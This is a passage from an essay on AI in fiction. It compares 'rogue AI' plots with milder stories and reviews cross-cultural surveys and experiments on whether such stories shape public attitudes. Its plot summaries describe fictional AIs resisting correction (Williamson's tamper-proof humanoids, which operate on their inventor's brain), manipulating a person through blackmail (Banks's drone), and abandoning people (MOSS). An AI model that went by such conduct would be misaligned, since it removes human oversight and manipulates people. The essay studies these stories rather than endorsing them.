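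*WALL-E* has the same theme and a happier ending. After centuries aboard a spaceship, people sit in floating chairs and look at screens. The ship's autopilot, AUTO, fights to stop them returning to Earth, so the film has the opponent that Forster's story lacks. But AUTO is obeying a secret order that a company boss gave some 700 years earlier, when he thought the planet could not be saved.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines that never break down. Astounding Science Fiction published it four months after Asimov's "Little Lost Robot". Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop where sleek black robots called humanoids sell themselves. Their purpose is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

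By the following evening, a humanoid has asked Underhill to sign over his business, and his bank has refused him any more credit. One of his salesmen has quit because the salesman's humanoid told him he no longer had to work. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid officer stops him and explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that humanoids will soon do all of it. When he gets home, another humanoid opens the kitchen door and reaches for his hat.

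Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids after a war on his home planet, to protect people from themselves. He made them tamper-proof, so he can't correct them. He tries and fails to destroy the brain that controls them, and they operate on his own brain until he is content. Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, tells them that he is perfectly happy and sits with his hands folded, because they have left him nothing to do. The humanoids forbid "anything dangerous, exciting, or new," according to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*.

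"With Folded Hands" is hard to classify. Sledge has lost control of his invention and it harms him, so the story meets the definition of a rogue-AI story. But the humanoids never rise up. They take over through free trials and legal forms, and the harm comes from the flawed instruction Sledge built into them, which they always follow.

The notes from Aberystwyth University describe Williamson's story as a variation on Forster's theme. Both stories are about dependence, but Forster's people suffer because the Machine fails, while Underhill suffers because the humanoids can't fail. Galaxy Press, a publisher, reports that Williamson, who wrote the story just after the Second World War, later connected it with the atomic bomb and with well-intentioned inventions that turn out disastrously. He gave the sequel, a novel, a more hopeful ending, which Campbell may have suggested, according to The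 Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Campbell was also Asimov's editor, so his liking for technology may have influenced several of the friendlier robot stories of the 1940s.

### Companionship and its costs

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, lonely after the end of his marriage, installs an operating system that names itself Samantha, and they fall in love. One day he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she tells him she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Later all the operating systems leave together for somewhere people can't follow.

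Samantha, an operating system in the film *Her*, escapes her makers' control. Every operating system in the world acts at once, which would start an uprising in another film, but these say goodbye and leave, and the harm they cause is heartbreak.

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people who let machines down. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains "digients", software creatures who live in a virtual world and learn slowly, as children do. The company that makes them goes out of business, and most customers get bored and switch theirs off. A few owners keep raising theirs for years, but everyone else eventually moves to a newer virtual world where the digients can't run, and the owners can't afford to convert them. One firm offers to pay for the conversion in return for the right to copy the digients and train the copies as sexual partners. The owners have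 to decide whether a digient can agree to that, and one owner finally accepts the offer, partly to save Ana from a bad bargain of her own.

Chiang, like Mary Shelley, asks what people owe the beings they create. Ana spends years and a good deal of money giving her digient the care that Victor Frankenstein never gave his creature. The digients whose owners give up on them take no revenge, so the harm stays out of sight. This makes neglect harder to turn into a thriller, though Shelley did it by having the neglected creature commit murders.

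In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a mother buys Klara, a solar-powered "Artificial Friend", for her sick daughter, Josie. The illness is a side effect of genetic editing meant to improve Josie's prospects. Klara slowly realises that the mother also wants her to impersonate Josie if she dies. Klara thinks the sun, which powers her, can also heal people, so she begs it to save Josie. Josie recovers, though Ishiguro leaves the reason open, and outgrows her need for a companion. Klara ends up in a scrapyard, going over her memories without resentment.

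Peter Brown's 2016 children's novel *The Wild Robot* and its 2024 film adaptation are gentler. A robot called Roz washes up on an island, accidentally crushes a goose's nest and raises the surviving gosling. Her model name, ROZZUM, is a nod to Čapek's robot-maker. Near the end, the manufacturer sends other robots to fetch her, and the animals fight them. So even this story includes a battle with machines, although those machines are only doing what the company wants.

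### Machines in government

Between 1987 and 2012, Iain M. Banks published a series of novels set in the Culture, a vast and wealthy society without money. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. The Minds are far cleverer than people and mostly fond of them, and people can do whatever they like.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best board-game players, is bored. A drone (a small intelligent machine) tempts him to cheat in a game and then blackmails him. He agrees to travel to the cruel Empire of Azad, where a very complicated game decides who becomes emperor. He thinks he is there to compete, but the Minds have sent him to bring the empire down. In the last lines we learn that the drone that blackmailed him has been handling him throughout. He gets home safely, and the empire's victims are probably better off.

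Cave and Dihal argue that people want machines with superhuman abilities and subhuman status. Banks's Minds have the abilities without the low status, so they have no master to revolt against. This answers the argument that useful machines are bound to rebel, but the people lose something. Gurgeh is free in every ordinary sense, yet he doesn't know what he is being used for. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), finds a society run by machines so repellent that he fights for the Culture's enemies.

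Even Banks needed trouble for his plots, and he mostly found it at the edges of the Culture, where its agents interfere with less happy societies. *Consider Phlebas* takes place during a war, so it isn't a milder story by the definition used here, though the war is with another species and not with the Minds.

### Comparing them with the revolt

The table takes one story from each group and sets it beside *The Terminator*.

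| Story | Who is at fault? | How fast does harm come? | Is there an enemy to defeat? | The plot in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | The machine, and the people who trusted it with weapons | Almost at once | Yes | A computer tries to wipe out humanity |
| "Runaround" | The manufacturer and a careless engineer | Over a few days | No, only a fault to find | A robot runs in circles because an order and a fear cancel out |
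| *The Machine Stops* | Nearly everyone | Over generations | No | People forget how to live without a machine, and it breaks down |
| *Her* | Perhaps nobody | Over months | No | A man falls in love with his operating system, and it leaves him |
| *The Player of Games* | The Minds, if anyone | Over years | Yes, but it is an empire of living people | Kindly machines trick a bored man into bringing down a cruel empire |

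Ease of summary doesn't seem to explain why people cite *The Terminator* more often. As the last column shows, *Her* and *The Machine Stops* are just as easy to sum up, though "Runaround" and the Culture novels need more explanation.

Who is to blame doesn't cleanly separate the milder stories from the rogue-AI stories either. Williamson, Forster and Chiang spread the blame to ordinary customers, which could make their stories uncomfortable to bring up. But *R.U.R.* blames customers too, and it is the model for the rogue-AI story.

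The clearest differences are that the milder stories usually have no enemy and unfold slowly. An enemy gives newspapers a face to print and the story an obvious way to end. The milder stories have duller remedies, such as wording orders carefully, learning how the power station works, and continuing to pay for the digients. Speed matters because the news is mostly about events. Newspapers can report a killing by a machine the next day, but there is no particular day on which to report that a society is gradually forgetting how to look after itself. "With Folded Hands" is the exception, since Underhill's life collapses in about a day and the humanoids have a striking appearance. It is still far less famous than *The Terminator*, but it had no hit film to spread it.

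### Do the milder stories lack an audience?

Several of the milder stories were popular. World Literature Today concedes that we can find stories in which AIs cooperate with people if we look hard, and gives *Interstellar* as an example, but says it is the retellings of *Frankenstein* "that really stick". *Interstellar* was among the most popular films of its year, and *WALL-E* and *The Wild Robot* also did well in cinemas. *Klara and the Sun* and the book of *The Wild Robot* were bestsellers. Chiang's novella first came out from a small press, but it reached many more readers in his collection *Exhalation*, which *The New York Times* named one of the ten best books of 2019.

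People do cite these works. In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one word, "her". SpaceX named two of its landing ships after spaceships in *The Player of Games*. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament mentioned Frankenstein's monster and Čapek, but it also said that Asimov's laws should be taken as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots. The Three Laws may well be the most quoted part of any robot story, but people quote them as a solution and seldom mention that Asimov's plots are about how they go wrong.

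Milder stories are cited when they suit the subject, but the subject is often danger. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, which quotes her, treats this as evidence of how hard the image is to dispel. But one would also expect the image in articles about risk. An article about loneliness or bad customer service would have less reason to use a killer robot.

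People also bring up a cautionary film whenever something goes wrong. James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, said, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." The remark opens the Associated Press list of AI films published by the South China Morning Post (2026). People have no such occasion to bring up a story in which a machine helps people, because they rarely comment on software that works.

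Milder stories are also cited less because they have no shared plot that one famous title could stand for. If 100 people each think of an AI story, fifty might think of a robot revolt and the other fifty might be divided evenly among the four milder groups. Revolt would then be four times as common as any other plot, even though it accounts for only half of the stories.

Conversation then widens the gap. Someone who mentions a story to make a point wants listeners to recognise it, so the safest choice is the one most of them know. If all 100 people reasoned this way, they would all mention the revolt, including the fifty who had been thinking of something else. This could happen even if nobody preferred frightening stories, as long as one plot had a modest lead. We would also expect groups with a different favourite to cite that instead, which fits the names of the SpaceX ships. Nobody seems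 to have counted how often people cite each kind of story when they talk about AI, so the size of the effect is still a guess.

### The stories that scholars miss

Some researchers think the trouble is what writers choose to write about. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* summarises interviews that Jenn Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling conducted in the summer of 2020. They asked 25 scholars of AI and its social effects which stories about AI dominate and which are missing.

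The scholars described two extremes. In one, AI is a "silver bullet" for political problems, and in the other it takes people's jobs or takes over their planet. Their most common fictional example was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL. Films such as *Ex Machina* and *WALL-E* came up less often. When asked what was missing, more than half of the scholars talked about art and creativity. Others wanted stories about health, education, the climate or fairness.

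Several of the scholars wanted stories about ordinary work. One pointed out that AI does a lot of good in factories, farms, supply chains and the post, where neither storytellers nor the public spend much time. But some admitted that such stories would be boring, and Chubb quotes one who said that "no-one likes a boring story".

Everyday subjects can evidently produce good plots, as long as something in them goes wrong. "Runaround" is a good adventure story about a routine errand that goes wrong because someone worded an order badly. One scientist suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in a story to see if it still makes sense. *The Machine Stops* holds up well by that test, and so does "Runaround", which becomes a story about a program with conflicting priorities.

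The interviews show what scholars think the public hears, and the interviewers assumed that some stories dominated when they asked about "dominant" ones. The scholars' wish for realism is also dated. In 2020 many of them regarded human-level AI as science fiction, and one dismissed as nonsense the idea that such systems could substitute for people. AI has since done much that they thought out of reach, so a story is no longer unrealistic just because it features a very capable machine.

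Another scholar wondered how different things would be if the first AI stories had been like *WALL-E* instead of *2001* and *The Terminator*, or if people had grown up with Japan's mostly harmless AI characters. Which stories came first may matter less than this suggests, since Asimov's obedient robots were in print decades before *The Terminator*, but the friendly robots lacked a default example that everybody knew.

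### Commissioning hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute has tried to increase the supply of milder stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asks teams to imagine futures with friendly AI. In one entry a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another digital nations have no territory. The institute has also been preparing a free course in imagining such worlds, and maps of possible futures for writers.

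It also joined Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation that works with screenwriters, in setting up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The contest first ran in 2022. In one prizewinning entry, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet and nature is recovering. In another, AI advisers draw on Indigenous knowledge to help a society live sustainably.

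"Why can't we imagine science fiction that gives us hope?" asks Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, in Scientific American. Banks wrote such fiction for 25 years, and others have written it too, which suggests that we don't lack imagination. About half of films with an AI character already have a friendly one, so a few more hopeful scripts would add little to the supply. They would change what people cite only if one became famous enough for strangers to recognise, which a contest can't ensure.

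The entries also show how hard it is to write a plot about a world where AI behaves well. The competition's futures are mostly descriptions of places, with no story yet. The script that won the Blue Sky contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and a murder starts the plot.

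## Is the rebellious machine a Western habit?

Nearly all the famous rogue-AI stories come from Europe or the United States, so studying them alone can't distinguish between two of the main explanations for the plot's success. If people everywhere have a threat bias, rogue-AI stories should be prominent everywhere. If writers repeat the plot because Shelley and Čapek made it famous, it should be less prominent where people grew up on other stories. Japan is the usual comparison.

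### The case for Japan

Japan's most famous robots are friends to children. Osamu Tezuka drew the comic *Astro Boy* between 1951 and 1981. In it, a scientist called Dr. Tenma builds Astro Boy to replace a lost son and then rejects him, much as Frankenstein rejects his creature. But a kinder scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, takes him in, and Astro Boy spends his life fighting crime. Doraemon, the robot cat of a comic that began in 1969, travels back from the twenty-second century to help a hapless schoolboy. The boy causes most of the trouble by misusing the cat's gadgets.

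Many writers explain these robots by religion, and *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) sets out their argument. In Shinto, Japan's oldest religion, spirits can live in objects, so a robot might have one as easily as a stone or a tree. The Buddhist roboticist Masahiro Mori thought that robots, like people, could realise their "Buddha-nature". Jews, Christians and Muslims believe instead in a God who created humanity and forbids idols, so someone who builds a humanlike machine seems to be taking God's place. In 1983 a writer named Yamamoto added neo-Confucianism to the explanation. This philosophy, popular among the samurai, has no creator and draws no line between mind and matter.

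*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) describes Kaplan's 2004 version of the argument, which is about pride. Kaplan argues that Westerners use machines to explain themselves, as when they compare the heart to a pump, so they feel less special whenever a machine does something only people could do before. He says the Japanese separate the natural from the artificial less strictly and see building a humanlike machine as a way of learning about nature.

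These arguments might explain why some people find a humanlike robot impious or disturbing, but they don't explain why it would rebel. Skynet has no human shape, and nobody in *The Terminator* worries about offending God. There is also little evidence that the religious ideas matter to people who like robots. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese researchers often mentioned Shinto to explain why their country accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in spirits.

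A simpler explanation is tradition. Astro Boy was a hit, and he may have become the robot Japanese people think of first, as the Terminator did elsewhere. But there is some evidence that the difference is older than Astro Boy. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, wrote that if people are nature's children, artificial people are its grandchildren.

### Japanese robots that revolt

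Bartneck and colleagues say that stories about robots taking over the world are less common in Japan, where a good robot may fight a human villain or other robots. They may be right, but they give only Western films as examples and don't count the Japanese ones.

Revolts are easy to find in Tezuka's own work. In his comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being learns that it isn't human and leads robots against people. In a long *Astro Boy* story from the 1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight attacks people who mistreat robots and tries to found a robot nation, and for a time Astro Boy takes his side. In *Phoenix*, Tezuka's most ambitious series, computers that govern underground cities quarrel and start a nuclear war. Even Doraemon has had to deal with a robot army, which comes to enslave humanity in a 1986 film. Those robots come from another planet, so the film is closer to *The War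 of the Worlds* than to *R.U.R.*

Some of the friendly robots also don't belong in the comparison. Japanese comics and cartoons are full of giant fighting machines, but a boy steers the "Ironman" of 1956 by remote control, and the heroes of *Mazinger Z* and *Gundam* pilot theirs from inside. These machines have no minds and can't rebel, so they aren't evidence that Japan trusts artificial minds.

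### Do the Japanese like robots more?

The best-known challenge to Japan's reputation for liking robots is a survey by Bartneck and colleagues. They asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 statements about robots, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". The ratings give three scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

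| Country | People | Aibo fans | Talking to and using robots | Robots' effect on society | Robots and emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
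| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Americans had the least negative attitude to dealing with robots, and the Japanese were the most uneasy about robots and emotion, but all the differences between the two countries could be due to chance. The Japanese were clearly more comfortable than the Germans and the Chinese with the idea of dealing with robots. The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that the Japanese are especially fond of robots, though it doesn't show that they are especially afraid of them. The fans had warmer attitudes than the other participants, so the averages probably make countries with many fans, including Japan and the United States, look more positive about robots than they are.

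To avoid a sample of robot fans, MacDorman and colleagues emailed randomly chosen academics at Indiana University and Osaka University. They got usable answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. Nearly all the Japanese participants were men, so the fairest comparison is between the men. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. The Japanese also felt slightly warmer towards robots than the Americans did, but both groups felt warmer towards people than towards robots.

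The participants also took a timed test of associations, in which they pressed one of two keys to sort silhouettes of robots, people, weapons and harmless objects. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key probably associates the two. Both nationalities associated weapons more with robots than with people, and the Americans did so somewhat more strongly. In a similar test with pleasant and unpleasant words, both groups preferred people to robots by the same margin.

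Later studies fit this pattern. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) compared 669 Japanese and Dutch people in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*. The Japanese were warmer towards robots when asked directly, but not on the indirect measures. In *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn found that British people felt more negatively about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. This result best supports the traditional contrast, because their questionnaire measures what they call the "Frankenstein syndrome".

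Japanese respondents may know their country's reputation for loving robots and answer accordingly, which would reconcile the direct and indirect results. But MacDorman and colleagues warn against treating the speed test as a measure of what people really think, because it also picks up associations from the surrounding culture that a person may not share. An American who has seen many films about killer robots might link robots with weapons and still not be afraid of them.

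### Why attitudes don't reveal stories

Surveys of attitudes toward robots are a poor guide to which stories dominate. Someone can like robots and know *The Terminator* by heart, or dislike them because of a lost job without ever having seen a film about one.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger survey for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. In 2019 they asked 10,005 people in eight countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Korea, how they felt about AI. They sorted the answers using 92 labels, one of which was "AI takes over", then merged the labels into the four groups in their title. Answers about a robot uprising therefore ended up in the same few groups as answers about privacy or jobs. They also cite a worldwide poll from the same year in which 41% of people expected AI mostly to help their country and 30% expected it mostly to harm it, with more favourable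 views in Asia than in the West. Different stories could explain that gap, but people in fast-growing economies may also have had better experiences of new technology.

In the winter of 2022–23, Bode and three colleagues asked about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States about fiction on AI in war. One of the four plots they described had a malevolent superintelligence that "overthrows its creators", which is much closer to a rogue-AI story than the vague description in the 2019 British survey by Cave and colleagues. Most people in all four countries said they knew such plots. The plot that people most often said had influenced their thinking was about smarter weapons that protect or attack on human orders. The uprising came second everywhere except in Japan, where it had little influence.

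These answers don't always match people's views on autonomous weapons. Indians and Americans were the most familiar with the plots, yet in Ipsos polls cited by Bode and colleagues, 56% of Indians supported such weapons in 2020, while 55% of Americans opposed them. The Japanese, who said the uprising had hardly influenced them, were also mostly opposed (59%). Some of them gave a reason unrelated to robots, such as "There should be no war".

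The Japanese result is the best evidence that the revolt plot matters less in some places than others, but it isn't strong. About a third of Japanese respondents said that none of the plots had influenced them, compared with 9% of Indian respondents, and they often chose "unsure" throughout the survey. They may just be more reluctant to say that fiction affects them. Kelley and colleagues warn of the opposite problem in India, where survey panelists are known for giving answers they think others want to hear.

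### India, China and Russia

More than a quarter of the Indian respondents in the survey by Bode and colleagues named a film or other work of Indian popular culture, especially *Robot*, its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. In *Robot* (2010), an android called Chitti falls in love with his inventor's fiancée. The inventor takes him apart, but a rival rebuilds him with a chip that makes him destructive, and he builds an army of copies. In *2.0* he returns as the hero, as the Terminator did. In *Ra.One* (2011), a video game villain escapes into the real world and kills the man who designed him. Indian audiences therefore have their own stories of machine revolt, though the makers of these films surely knew Hollywood's versions. Still, one respondent insisted that "Indians don't fear AI".

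*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, covers how people picture intelligent machines in different parts of the world, from Chile to Singapore. Wu Yan, one of its contributors on China, also spoke at a 2020 seminar that the Berggruen Institute summarises in *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*. According to Wu, robots in Chinese stories from before the late 1970s were mostly educational and obedient. Around 1980, writers began to ask what moral rules an intelligent machine should follow, and later generations worried about machines that hide their intentions or rebel.

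Machines in Chinese stories seem to have gone from obedient servants to rebels in a few decades, a change that took more than two thousand years in Europe. A threat bias could explain the change, since a frightening version of a story may gradually replace a gentle one, but imitation could explain it just as well. The novelist Chen Qiufan said at the seminar that a whole generation of Chinese science fiction writers started out by imitating Western ones, and Zhang said that it is hard to exaggerate the influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong.

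The most famous Chinese example, MOSS in the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), resembles HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and has a similar red camera eye. In the film, engines are pushing the Earth away from a dying sun, and MOSS is the computer that runs the space station guiding it. When MOSS calculates that the mission will fail, it decides to abandon everyone on Earth. But it is following a backup plan that the world's government approved, so it is a rebel only to the people it leaves behind.

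Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, attributes some Chinese philosophers' calm about AI partly to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. This resembles the argument about Japan and has the same weakness, since philosophers are not typical of cinema audiences. According to an article on Big Think, attitudes in China are contradictory, and the idea of a natural Chinese sympathy with AI is convenient for the country's businesses and its geopolitical ambitions.

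Russian writers got the plot directly from Čapek. Alexei Tolstoy adapted *R.U.R.* in 1924 as *Riot of the Machines*, in which he called the robots "workers". Gateway to Russia's *8 Soviet movies about robots that you can watch for free online* describes the film *Loss of Sensation* (1935), in which an idealistic engineer invents robots to make work easier and capitalists use them to kill protesting workers. The film was probably the Moscow one that Čapek complained about in his newspaper column that year, though its robots do what their owners want. It is a story about misuse and blames the owners, as one would expect from a Soviet studio.

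Soviet children later had a robot closer to Doraemon. In the television series *Visitor from the Future*, a sensitive android called Werther helps a group of children fight space pirates. Anton Pervushin's chapter on Soviet science fiction in *Imagining AI* has both kinds of robot in its title, "The Evil Robot and the Funny Robot".

### How Hollywood spoils the test

The tradition is present in all of these countries. *R.U.R.* played in Tokyo in 1924, before Astro Boy's creator was born, and the *Terminator* films have earned most of their money outside the United States. The publisher of *Imagining AI* says that Hollywood's stories dominate how people see AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond".

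Similarities between countries are almost useless as evidence. If Indians and Americans both know the revolt plot, the reason could be a threat bias they share or films they have both seen. Differences are more informative because they have persisted through a century of shared plays and films. If a threat bias were all that mattered, the revolt plot should have had as much influence in Japan as in France, but it apparently didn't. If the survey answers are reliable, local tradition or Japan's rejection of war since 1945 must account for some of the gap.

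Stories from before 1818 could not have been influenced by Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In an old Chinese tale from the Daoist book *Liezi*, a craftsman shows King Mu an artificial man who sings and dances. The figure winks at the king's concubines but threatens nobody. The king is furious at the winking and is about to execute the craftsman, who quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue.

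A Japanese tale from several centuries before *Frankenstein* is much closer to a revolt. Families throw out their old household tools at the end of the year, and the tools, angry at being discarded after long service, turn into demons and start killing people. Buddhist teaching eventually reforms them. Nobody in the story set out to make a mind, so it isn't quite about a rogue AI, but the tools' grievance is similar to that of Čapek's Robots. The tale also comes from the same belief in spirits that supposedly makes Japanese robots friendly.

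## Do the stories change what people believe about AI?

Japan and Britain have different robot stories and somewhat different feelings about robots, but that doesn't show that the stories caused the feelings. Most research on the question starts from cultivation, the theory that long exposure to a medium's typical portrayals shapes what people believe about the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976, in work on American television. Television shows far more violence than most viewers encounter, so they expected heavy viewers to think the world more dangerous than it is. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres, including science fiction.

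Cultivation could affect people's estimates, such as how soon a machine might match human intelligence, or their attitudes, such as whether that would be good. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) uses this distinction to study how news and entertainment relate to people's expectations of AI.

The theory doesn't clearly predict that science fiction makes people afraid of AI. About half of the films with an AI character have a friendly one, so someone who watches a lot of science fiction sees many friendly machines like C-3PO as well as hostile ones like Skynet. Heavy viewing should cause fear only if the hostile machines make a stronger impression.

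### Why surveys can't show cause

Most studies use surveys to look for a link between how much science fiction people watch and what they think of AI. A link could mean that films changed people's minds, but it could also mean that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction, or that something else causes both.

Suppose films change nobody's opinion of AI, and 40 people in every 100 love gadgets. The gadget lovers rate AI 3 out of 4, and everyone else rates it 2. Of the 40 gadget lovers, 30 watch a lot of science fiction, but only 15 of the other 60 do. The 45 heavy viewers then give AI an average of 2.67, and the other 55 people give it 2.18. Heavy viewers rate AI about half a point higher because more of them love gadgets.

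Researchers can adjust for age, education and anything else they ask about, but not for traits they didn't ask about, such as a love of gadgets. Surveying the same people twice helps because it shows whose opinions changed. Even then, heavy viewers may change their minds for reasons unrelated to films.

### What the surveys found

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the stronger design, surveying 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, using three questions about developing, funding and banning it.

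How much science fiction people watched made almost no difference to their support for AI. Each step up a four-step viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, went with a 0.02-point change in support, which could easily be chance. But people who followed technology news almost every day became about a third of a point more supportive than those who rarely did. News stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger.

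Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology with friends or family scored 1.77, and those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones. But all these combinations together explained less than 1% more of the differences between people, so they are little more than a reason for further research.

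The survey also asked what first came to mind when people thought about artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned science fiction, including *The Terminator* or Skynet (35 times), *I, Robot* (15), *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (12) and HAL (10). Far more people (554) just said something about robots. This is better evidence about recall than the British survey, where only a handful of people mentioned fiction. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, so a rogue AI can be the first thing that comes to mind without making a person hostile to AI.

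For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues also studied Americans, using focus groups and an online survey that drew 1,222 responses. They found that people's knowledge of AI was patchy, and that their beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. As with the gadget lovers' scores, this doesn't show which came first. Someone who already thinks that real machines will soon have feelings is likely to find films about such machines realistic.

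In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't yet exist: uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for uploading minds and 0.16 points more for making planets habitable, on a scale from 0 to 4. For science news, both figures were about 0.4. The uploading result is odd if frightening stories make people fear a technology, since *Black Mirror* has shown a man keeping uploaded minds as servants and a museum that electrocutes one over and over. A frightening story may still make a technology seem exciting, or people who find the idea exciting may seek out the stories.

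### Familiar ideas and frightening ones

The British survey by Cave and colleagues asked people whether they had heard each of the eight hopes and fears, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it would come true. It didn't ask how much science fiction they watched.

| Idea about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
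| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The four ideas that people knew best were also the four they thought likeliest. Cultivation theory predicts this for estimates of likelihood, but it would also happen if storytellers and journalists preferred ideas that already seemed plausible. Concern did not follow familiarity in the same way. Only 20% had heard the idea that people might come to prefer AI to each other, but it worried as many people as the much better-known idea of becoming redundant, and more people than the idea of an uprising.

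The table compares ideas rather than people, so it can't show whether people who had heard of the uprising feared it more than those who hadn't. Even with the survey's vague description of the uprising, only about one in five people expected it to affect them personally.

Films may have had a more basic influence on what people think AI is. When asked in the survey how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues attribute this partly to films and books, which usually give AI a body, and partly to the real overlap between AI and robotics. They worry that people who picture a robot with a gun will overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

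### Experiments with films and pictures

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing what they watch by assigning films at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed full-length films to 56 young adults, most of them women in their early twenties. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists sent to interview a man who is building a time machine. Everyone answered questions about robots that care for old people, right after the film and again about two weeks later.

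The robot film gave people a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. Their clarity scores were 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale, and still 0.97 higher two weeks later. But the film did not measurably make them more willing to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later. With so few participants, the true effect immediately after the film could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of nearly two thirds.

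Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect instead, which they calculate in three steps:

- The film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
- Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a feeling that care robots suited the person's own principles and life.
- Each extra point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one.

Multiplying the three gives a rise of 0.30 points in willingness. Since the overall rise was only 0.16, something else about the film must have reduced it. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better also puts some people off. The calculation is weaker than it looks, because the study randomized only which film people saw. The second and third steps are correlations, with the same problem as the surveys. People who already like the idea of a robot carer may find it easier to picture one.

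The experiment is better evidence that a film can teach people what a technology is than that it can make them want it. The film's robot was also friendly. Appel and colleagues accept that a film that showed the robot as a dangerous result of human pride might have had a more negative effect, but they didn't test one. They also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an informational leaflet about it.

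Brewer and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in which people saw AI described either as a source of progress or as a danger that might get out of control. Some also saw pictures of menacing AIs such as Skynet and Ultron, and others saw pictures of friendly helper robots. Support for AI was highest when a hopeful description came with a friendly robot and lowest when a gloomy one came with a menacing machine. This suggests that putting a picture of the Terminator next to a newspaper article about the risks of AI may strengthen the article's effect. It is weaker evidence about films, because viewers spend two hours with the characters and know that the story is made up.

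Nobody in these experiments watched *The Terminator* or anything like it. In the obvious experiment, researchers would show one group a rogue-AI film and another a milder film about AI, then ask both groups about real AI immediately and again some weeks later. Even that would test only the effect of one extra film, and most adults have been hearing about killer robots since childhood. Cultivation theory is about the effects of decades of viewing, and researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without these stories.

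### The imagination gap

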